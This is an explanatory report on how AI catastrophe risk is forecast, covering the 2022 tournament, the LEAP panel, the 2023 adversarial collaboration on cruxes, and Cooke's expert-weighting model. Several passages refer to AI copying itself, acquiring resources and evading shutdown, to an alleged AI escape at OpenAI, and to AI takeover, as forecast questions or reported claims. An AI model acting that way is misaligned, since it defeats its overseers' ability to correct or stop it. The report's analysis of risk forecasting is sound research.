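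The expert groups could also be small and junior. Eight of the 14 experts on biological risk were graduate students, and only seven of the 14 completed the closing survey. Williams expects they were more worried about catastrophe than people at an ordinary health security conference would be, partly because the organisers had advertised on an effective altruism forum.

Selection could also have narrowed the measured gap between experts and superforecasters. Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend about 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the experts were wrong and the tournament was not worth their time. If many others felt the same way, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general, and the real gap is wider than the tournament found.

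There is also some doubt about how strictly the organisers chose the superforecasters. One participant later wrote online that the organisers had apparently counted them as a superforecaster when they were not one. This is a single anecdote, and the participant may have misunderstood their classification. But doing well in a later company tournament may be less demanding than reaching the top 2% of the original contest.

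Even genuine superforecasters have less of a proven advantage over experts than people often assume. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, found surprisingly few studies that compare the two. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The review also rejects the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, which it traces to a result about the best way to combine many people's forecasts.

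### Percentages and odds

The institute asked several hundred members of the public similar questions. Their median estimates were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, between those of the tournament's two groups. Karger first thought that he could have surveyed people on the internet instead of experts.

The researchers then questioned the same people again, this time listing the true probabilities of eight or ten rare events and asking for answers as odds of "1 in X". The median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, and the median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts mentions the first drop, of nearly six orders of magnitude, in discussing its own survey.

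The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which change caused the result. A follow-up suggests that the examples mattered a lot. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest probability that remained. These people seem to have meant "very unlikely" and chosen the closest number on offer. If so, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million reliably shows what they believed.

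Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez first guessed below 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is around 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000, which is much closer to the right answer of about 1 in 50,000.

Nobody had repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts by September 2024. An institute employee argued that it would affect them less, since experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that even if the employee was right, the estimates could still fall a thousandfold. In the tournament, both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes at 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, so they could give tiny percentages when they thought the evidence called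 for them. That makes it less likely that the experts who gave 3% for AI really meant "almost never".

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

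The two groups were further apart on AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
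| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, this realistically shifts the odds in the experts' favour by a factor of about three, so they deserve some credit, but not much. Multiplying the four ratios together would give a factor of about 65, but only if the results were independent, and all four came about largely because language models improved faster than almost anyone had expected.

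The experts' lead may also owe less to their knowledge of AI than to a habit of expecting rapid change. People who specialise in a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, and AI happened to progress quickly. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, where progress was slower than expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

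Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the distance from the middle of a field to its top sixth. But individuals failed to beat two rules that require no expertise, which are to assume that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. Even the combined forecast did not beat the second rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules suit both kinds of question, but neither rule helps much in forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe.

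### Why accuracy did not settle the argument

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would help show whose long-range estimates to trust. They found that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of several long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Neither the worried participants nor the sceptics were, on the whole, bad forecasters, so neither side can use the scores to dismiss the other. A minister who wanted to adopt the views of the best forecasters would find no reason in these data to prefer a high estimate of the risk to a low one.

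But this doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-range questions. Before scoring any forecasts, Karger and his colleagues compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their short-range forecasts were much the same. People who make similar short-range forecasts get similar scores, whatever they believe about 2100, so the test had little chance of separating the two groups. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. The sample was also small. Even if all 169 people had stayed to the end, chance alone could easily have produced a correlation of 0.15 in either direction, and a real correlation of that size could have gone undetected.

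The result also does not mean that the two sides' estimates are equally good. One side could be much closer to the truth for reasons that a question about benchmark scores in 2024 does not test. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030 and may be more revealing, because some of them divide the groups more sharply. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists.

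### A standing panel

The institute's next large project used regular surveys instead of long arguments. Since June 2025 it has asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a new set of questions each month, and it plans to continue until 2028. At launch the panel included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

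These experts are more eminent than those in the tournament, whom Karger described as younger than most people would expect and recruited in a "somewhat ad hoc" way. More than half of the computer scientists and nearly four-fifths of the economists were professors, and 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute still chose whom to invite, and members had to want to answer questions about AI every month. The policy group is the largest, and some of its members come from organisations that exist because of concern about AI. But the mix of professions may not matter much. In the first three surveys, 7.8% of the institute's question-by-question comparisons between groups of experts showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

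The first report made a serious wording mistake when it stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days. The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose that scenario as the best match for reality. An expert could answer 23% because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "slow", and so saw no chance of most of the panel choosing "rapid", or because they saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose "rapid" and otherwise expected nobody to. Critics spotted the problem in November 2025, and the institute corrected the report within days. Some of them also objected that even the "slow" scenario described very capable AI, so people who expected less progress had no suitable option.

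A later dispute began when the institute, in a February 2026 summary of its fifth survey, described superforecasters as the group most optimistic about AI's progress at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the full report gave a very different picture. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute. Both disputes are a reason to check the exact question before quoting a LEAP figure.

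### Has the gap narrowed?

Superforecasters now largely agree with the experts about AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the panel's fourth survey, in which the two groups mostly expected similar progress. Where they differed, the experts usually expected more. By the spring of 2026, some of those differences had reversed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups gave a median 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the 2022 tournament, which used a different definition of advanced AI, superforecasters expected it 14 years later than the experts did.

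The same survey repeated a question from 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap over nine months in which both groups watched AI improve. Four months of argument in 2022 had done much less to bring the two groups' views together.

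The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophe, using the tournament's threshold of 10% of the world's population dying within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For 2030, the figures are 0.08% and 1%. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress is more dangerous, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one on this scale could happen.

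These estimates are lower than those of the tournament's AI experts, who gave 12% without assuming that progress would be rapid. In the slow scenario, the LEAP experts' 2% is the same as the superforecasters' figure from 2022. The lower expert estimates are surprising because AI improved much faster than expected in between. The most likely explanation is that these are different experts, with more economists and professors among them and probably fewer effective altruists. If so, the choice of experts changed the estimates more than discussion among the participants did in 2022. The questions also differed, though, because the LEAP estimates assume a particular scenario and the tournament's estimates were overall ones.

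Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about a much smaller disaster. They gave a median probability of 70% that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters and experts both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic's models. The order did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

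The Forecasting Research Institute summary gives only the experts' medians for the risk of mass death from AI, so the narrower gap between experts and superforecasters on AI progress doesn't show that their estimates of that risk have also moved closer. In 2022 both groups already expected advanced AI well before the end of the century, yet the experts thought a catastrophe six times as likely as the superforecasters did.

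## Opposed teams: the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The 2022 tournament did not establish whether its two sides disagreed for deep reasons or had just argued badly. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a much smaller group of 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "sceptics", who worked together for eight weeks. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a format that dealt with several complaints about the tournament. Moderators started discussions on the main points of dispute and stepped in when exchanges turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view and then look for questions that might settle the dispute. The organisers paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median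 concerned participant 31.

The collaboration made little difference to the estimates. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these changes had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs.

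The collaboration defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Like the tournament's definitions, this leaves out an AI takeover with many survivors. But when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two teams' medians were 32% and 1%, so the definition can't account for most of the gap between them.

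### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement:

- The two sides had not engaged properly or did not understand each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They disagreed about matters much broader than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

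Misunderstanding seems to explain fairly little of the disagreement. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and their lists for the other side mostly matched what its members had written. A reader commenting beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out one notable omission. Concerned participants argued that many things must go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics left this out when describing the concerned case. The sceptics' own favourite argument was the reverse, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. So some of them may have missed how differently the other side saw the default outcome.

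The project's organisers gave the sceptics a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and other reading recommended by Open Philanthropy staff, and held three question sessions for them with experts on AI risk. The concerned group received no comparable introduction to the case for scepticism. The results are therefore good evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments, but weaker evidence against the idea that worried people spend too much time with one another.

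### Cruxes and how to value them

In this project, a crux was a question that would resolve fairly soon, usually by 2030, and whose answer would change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and spent about an hour each on four.

A good crux has to be both uncertain and relevant. Learning that AI had killed thousands of people might change a sceptic's mind completely, but a sceptic who is sure it won't happen by 2030 expects to learn almost nothing from waiting to see. The "value of information" combines the two. It measures how much uncertainty the answer would remove on average, where the uncertainty in a probability p is

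H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This is zero when p is 0 or 1, and highest at 50%.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. Her estimates for the two outcomes, weighted by the chance of each, must average 20%, since otherwise she would already have a reason to change her mind. If AI can't do this by 2030, her estimate should therefore fall to (20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65, or about 15.7%.

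Using logarithms to base 10, Alice's uncertainty is now H(0.20) = 0.2173. It would be 0.2575 after a "yes" and 0.1888 after a "no", for a weighted average of 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1888 = 0.2128. The crux is worth the difference, 0.0045. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.2173, so the crux is worth about 2% of the maximum. This is about as good as the concerned group's best questions were for its median member.

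Sceptics are even more constrained. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher.

Participants' predictions of how events would change their estimates were also unreliable. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if two AI disasters with rising death tolls occurred by 2030. When the organisers asked again and allowed an hour, the median answer was 17%. This was below the group's starting estimate, so the event they had first said would raise their estimate would now lower it. Concerned participants also expected most new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered those estimates during the project because politicians had started to take notice.

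### The best crux closed about a twentieth of the gap

The question that most reduced the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild.

To measure the effect, the researchers looked at all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant and picked the median pair, whom they called Blake and Yael.

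| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a "yes" on the crux | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two forecasts of the crux into a single 22% chance of a "yes". They used a logarithmic measure of disagreement to calculate that the gap of 22.7 percentage points would shrink on average by 5.35%, or about 1.2 points. Simply averaging the last two gaps in the table gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

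The gap between Yael and Blake is expected to shrink because the likelier answer, "no", would reassure Yael. A "yes" would widen it, making Yael much more worried and Blake only slightly more so. The expected change depends on whose odds of a "yes" one uses. At Blake's 15%, the gap shrinks by about 1.8 points on average. At Yael's 31.5%, it doesn't shrink on average, since Yael has no reason to expect to become less worried.

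Other questions were less useful. The median member of each group would not have changed their estimate if they had learned that the US economy had grown by 4% a year, or that the US government had required testing before release.

Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, which may be the most useful result for anyone choosing judges. For sceptics, the question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say that their risk estimates had halved. That news would have cut the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered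 said it would not change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think people were treating their peers' opinions as a sign that new evidence had turned up. Even so, a panel drawn from one camp would probably do little to persuade the other.

### A thousand years instead of a century

The groups came much closer to agreement when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

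| Period | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because medians need not add up.)

Counting a wider range of harms before 2100 cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates from more than 160 to less than 5, though the gap in percentage points grows. Extending the period past 2100 then brings the totals close together. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics expected AI's physical abilities to lag behind its mental ones, and a long tail of important tasks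 to keep needing people.

Many of the sceptics, then, were not saying that AI is safe. Some called their own estimates worryingly high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. Still, the agreement over a thousand years deserves less weight than the disagreement over this century. Nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and forecasters who answer 30% or 40% may mean "I don't know".

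The disagreement about timing reflected a deeper one about evidence. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this difference had little to do with temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. The project did not test whether the concerned participants trust such arguments on other subjects, which would be useful to know.

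### What the staffing allows

The organisers chose the sceptics from tournament entrants who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine of the 11 were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the other team, the organisers wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. They began with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely, largely through the effective altruism community.

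This recruitment left out everyone in between. Neither the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey, at 5%, nor the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament, at 3%, would have qualified for either team. The figures of 20% and 0.12% therefore don't represent experts and forecasters in general, and the gap between them doesn't measure how widely expert opinion is spread. The equal team sizes don't show that opinion divides equally either, because the organisers decided in advance to have 11 people on each team.

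The design can show that a disagreement survives when well-informed people work on it for weeks, and what participants say would change their minds. But nearly all the superforecasters were on one side and most of the specialists were on the other, so it can't show whether expertise causes concern. To test that, a better design would also recruit worried superforecasters and sceptical machine-learning researchers.

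Open Philanthropy's role as funder is a fair cause for suspicion. Its staff suggested participants and reading, and one of its experts spoke to the sceptics. Under the small print, a panel of its researchers would also decide whether AI had caused any catastrophe. But critics of the tournament had complained that nobody there could argue the case for concern properly, and Open Philanthropy was well placed to know who could. Despite its involvement, the project did not convert the sceptics.

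### The cruxes since 2023

Most of the questions run until 2030, so only a "yes" can be settled before then. AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, which probably resolves one of the questions as "yes". This should not have changed anyone's estimate of the risk much. The median sceptic had said the risk would be 0.12% if AI solved novel problems in mathematics, and the median concerned participant had said 20%, slightly less than before.

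The METR question is harder to judge. The November 2026 lawsuit alleges an escape at OpenAI. If it happened, it would be evidence of part of what the question describes, but a "yes" requires an evaluator to find all three abilities. The sceptics' favourite crux is also unresolved, and the institute's 2026 summary on catastrophe gave no superforecaster median from which to guess the answer.

Some questions that were not useful as cruxes will still be good tests of the forecasters' accuracy. Concerned participants gave an 80% chance that the US would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, and sceptics gave 10%. A "yes" would favour the concerned group's forecast by 8 to 1, and a "no" would favour the sceptics' by 4.5 to 1. However, a correct forecast about regulation is only weak evidence that a group is right about extinction.

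### A court for scientific facts

The 2023 project had advocates but no judge. In the 1970s, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a "science court" that would have both. Advocates for each side of a technical dispute would present their evidence and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from other fields. The panel would then publish its findings on the disputed facts and leave policy decisions to elected officials.

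A task force of a presidential advisory group set out the proposal for a science court in the journal *Science* in 1976, later reprinted as *The Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz, 1993). Kantrowitz served on the task force with a Stanford biologist and the president of Rockefeller University. In May 1976, Physics Today (1976) reported that the group had not decided how to mix written and oral argument, chosen an issue for a trial run or set a timetable. The federal government never put the court into operation, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

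One objection is that whoever frames the question for the court has already made a value judgement about which harms matter. A defender can reply that officials already make that judgement, less openly, and that a ruling on a narrow factual point is still useful to people who disagree about everything else. Such a ruling is useful for a claim like "weaker models can reproduce this attack", which a court could have examined in the Fable dispute. It is much less useful for estimating the chance of extinction by 2100, because the two sides agree on most of the observable facts but draw different conclusions from them.

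Another objection is that advocates try to win, and a better speaker may win with a worse argument. The reply is that committee members have biases too, and nobody can cross-examine them. Judges from outside the field have less at stake but also know less, which is roughly the trade-off in the tournament's use of superforecasters. In the 2023 project, a losing side could easily have said that the judges shared the other side's way of thinking.

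### Reasons without agreement

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have a mixed record of changing minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said someone had, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's intuition held, which is a gain even if both sides keep their theories. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which isn't possible for human extinction.

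Opposed teams are good at turning a vague disagreement into specific claims. In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 more questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. A minister who commissioned such work would learn what to monitor. They would also learn that several years without signs of self-replicating AI would reassure many of the people who are now most worried. But the minister would still have to choose between risk estimates of 20% and 0.12%, or find a way to combine them.

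## Structured expert elicitation: weighting judges by tested accuracy

Averaging the two estimates gives very different results depending on the kind of average. The ordinary mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. Neither calculation uses any evidence about which camp has better judgement.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician formerly at Delft University of Technology, developed a form of structured expert elicitation called the classical model, in which experts first take a test and the judgments of those who do well get more weight. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as a key aid to decisions during the volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat between 1995 and 2018. Other studies have used it for bioterror agents, political violence and the melting of ice sheets.

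### Scoring an expert

Each expert answers two kinds of question. The target questions are the ones the study is meant to inform, and nobody can answer them yet. The test questions come from the same field, and the experts don't know the answers, but the organisers do or will later. For each question, an expert gives three numbers. For example, an expert asked how many ransomware attacks a country's police recorded last year might answer 200, 500 and 1,500, meaning there is a 5% chance the true number is below 200, a 50% chance it is below 500 and a 95% chance it is below 1,500.

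The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* gives a formula for comparing these expected shares (p) with the shares an expert actually achieves (s) over N questions:

D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

D is zero if the shares match exactly and rises as they move apart. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. With enough questions, analysts can calculate this probability from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

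Here are three imaginary experts who each answer 20 questions:

| | Below the 5% figure | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% figure | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30.0 | 0.0000014 |
| Expert C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 |

For expert A, the last two intervals match expectations and add zero to D, so D = 40 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 83% of the time. Expert B is severely overconfident. Twelve of the 20 true answers fell outside B's ranges, when only two should have, which would happen to a calibrated expert about once in a million tests.

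Expert C gave ranges so wide that nothing fell outside them and still scored 0.24, so the calibration score does little to discourage vague answers. The model therefore has a second score, for information, which rewards narrow ranges. In its simplest form, it is

I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

averaged over the questions, where r is the share of the whole scale that each interval covers. The scale runs from the lowest to the highest figure any expert gave, or to the true answer if that lies further out, plus a margin. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 40 and 60 gets an information score of 0.56. One who answers 30, 40 and 50 gets 1.15, so halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score.

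### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Suppose A's information score is 0.56 and B's is 1.15. A's weight is 0.83 × 0.56, or about 0.46. B's would be 0.0000016, roughly 300,000 times smaller, and any ordinary cut-off would make it zero. Because calibration scores vary much more than information scores, an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving more precise estimates.

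The cut-off is meant to keep experts honest by ensuring that they can get the best expected score in the long run only by stating their real beliefs. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. This often leaves very few experts with any influence. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies, and in 12 of them one optimised version of the combination gave all the weight to the best expert.

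To combine the experts' judgments, the analyst takes a weighted average of their probability distributions. Averaging their three numbers instead is easier but can give badly wrong results. If one expert is confident that a quantity lies between 1 and 3, and another is confident that it lies between 7 and 9, averaging their numbers gives a confident range of 4 to 6, which both think is wrong. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. In 18 of the 33 studies, averaging the numbers produced forecasts that failed a conventional statistical test of calibration at the 5% level.

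Most individual experts fail that test too. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* reports that only 140 of 530 experts in studies since 2006 passed. About 95% of perfectly calibrated people would have passed. Many of the studies had only about ten test questions, which makes the test lenient. Someone whose ranges miss the truth three times in ten, instead of the expected once, can still score 0.31, while the same pattern over 20 questions would score 0.07. Three-quarters of the experts failed anyway, which is a good reason not to rely on credentials when choosing judges.

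### Delphi and IDEA

Other protocols try to improve experts' estimates through discussion instead of scoring the experts. The best known is Delphi, developed at RAND in the 1950s and used in the 272-expert survey of AI risks. Experts see only an anonymous summary of one another's answers before revising their own, which should stop them from deferring to whoever is most senior.

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a variant with more direct conversation. Experts study the question and answer it alone, discuss their answers as a group, then answer again privately, and the organisers combine the second set of answers. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence by letting experts choose their own range and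 then say how sure they are of it.

Neither protocol shows who is well calibrated. Agreement after discussion may mean that people shared useful evidence, or that the minority gave in. Organisers can add Cooke's test questions to either protocol, but this means more work for the experts.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, but this is weak evidence because the researchers scored both on the same questions they had used to set the performance weights. A better test would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become known. Researchers instead hold back some of the test questions, calculate the weights from the rest, and check how well the weighted judgments predict the answers to the questions they held back.

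Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, was the first to raise the problem. He left out one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in nine. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still do better in nine or more studies about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng extended his approach to 28 studies and then to 40, and found that performance weights did worse on questions left out of the calculation.

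However, leaving out one question at a time is somewhat biased against performance weighting. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the combination used to predict that question. For example, the expert with three misses in ten goes from 0.31 to 0.73 if the analyst drops one of the misses. Eggstaff and colleagues instead split the questions in every possible way, which gave 75 million predictions. In 74% of them, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median. Because these predictions overlap heavily, they provide far less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would.

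Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of each study's questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, averaging over all such splits. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, and the probability of a result that good by chance was 0.001. They scored better because their ranges were narrower. Their information score was about double that of equal weights, while their calibration score was only about 75% as high, so the combined score, which is the product of the two, was roughly 1.5 times as high.

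Whether this counts as a success depends on the forecast's purpose. An engineer choosing between two designs may accept slightly worse calibration for a much narrower range. Someone judging catastrophic risk needs to know how often the truth lies above the range, and equal weights may be safer for that. The tests also rest on little data, since a study with ten questions leaves only two for checking the result.

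Cooke co-wrote this defence of his own method, but he and a colleague had also shared the data from 45 earlier studies with other researchers, so critics could run their own tests. A sensible compromise is to report both combinations. If they differ a lot, the conclusion depends on a few people, and readers should know who they are.

### Nine experts on AI and ransomware

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapt structured elicitation to AI for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They break the expected yearly damage from cyberattacks into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They first estimate each factor for a world without useful AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular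 benchmark task but nothing harder. Analysts can reuse these estimates for a new AI model by testing which benchmark tasks it can solve.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. A panel of human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers approached 43 people with an established record in cybersecurity or experience in similar studies, and nine agreed. Each had to provide about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after an online workshop led by superforecasters. This workload may explain why so few accepted. Nobody knows whether the other 34 would have given higher or lower estimates.

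The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the difference arises because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Two sets of answers looked like mistakes. One expert apparently overlooked the figure for a world without AI and gave an estimate for a world with AI that was only a third of it. Another gave the same estimate at every level of AI capability.

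The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as someone who takes disagreement seriously might. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The low correlations are some evidence that a few experts were overconfident, but they don't measure accuracy, because a lone dissenter with a narrow range may be right.

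Cooke's test would have given better evidence. The experts received forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises, but the final calculation weighted all nine equally, regardless of their scores. If they had passed at the same rate as the experts in Cooke's records, only two or three would have been acceptably calibrated.

The study also does not directly assess catastrophic risk. It measures harm in dollars and leaves out improvements in defence. The experts estimated average damage. Murray and colleagues say rare, extreme losses need a separate model, and they advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The figures for "current" AI describe models from 2025, which are now well out of date.

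### Too few people who know both subjects

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants thought that useful estimates require people who understand both AI and the particular harm, and that such people are very rare. The shortage is probably worse for biological weapons than for hacking, since biologists have less reason to work with AI than security researchers do. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as more people learn how AI systems work in practice.

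Superforecasters could fill some of the gap, but the workshop left open whether they can judge something as technical as how much a model would help with one step of an attack. On a mixed panel, specialists could explain the mechanism and forecasters could challenge the numbers, much as the superforecasters did in the ransomware study.

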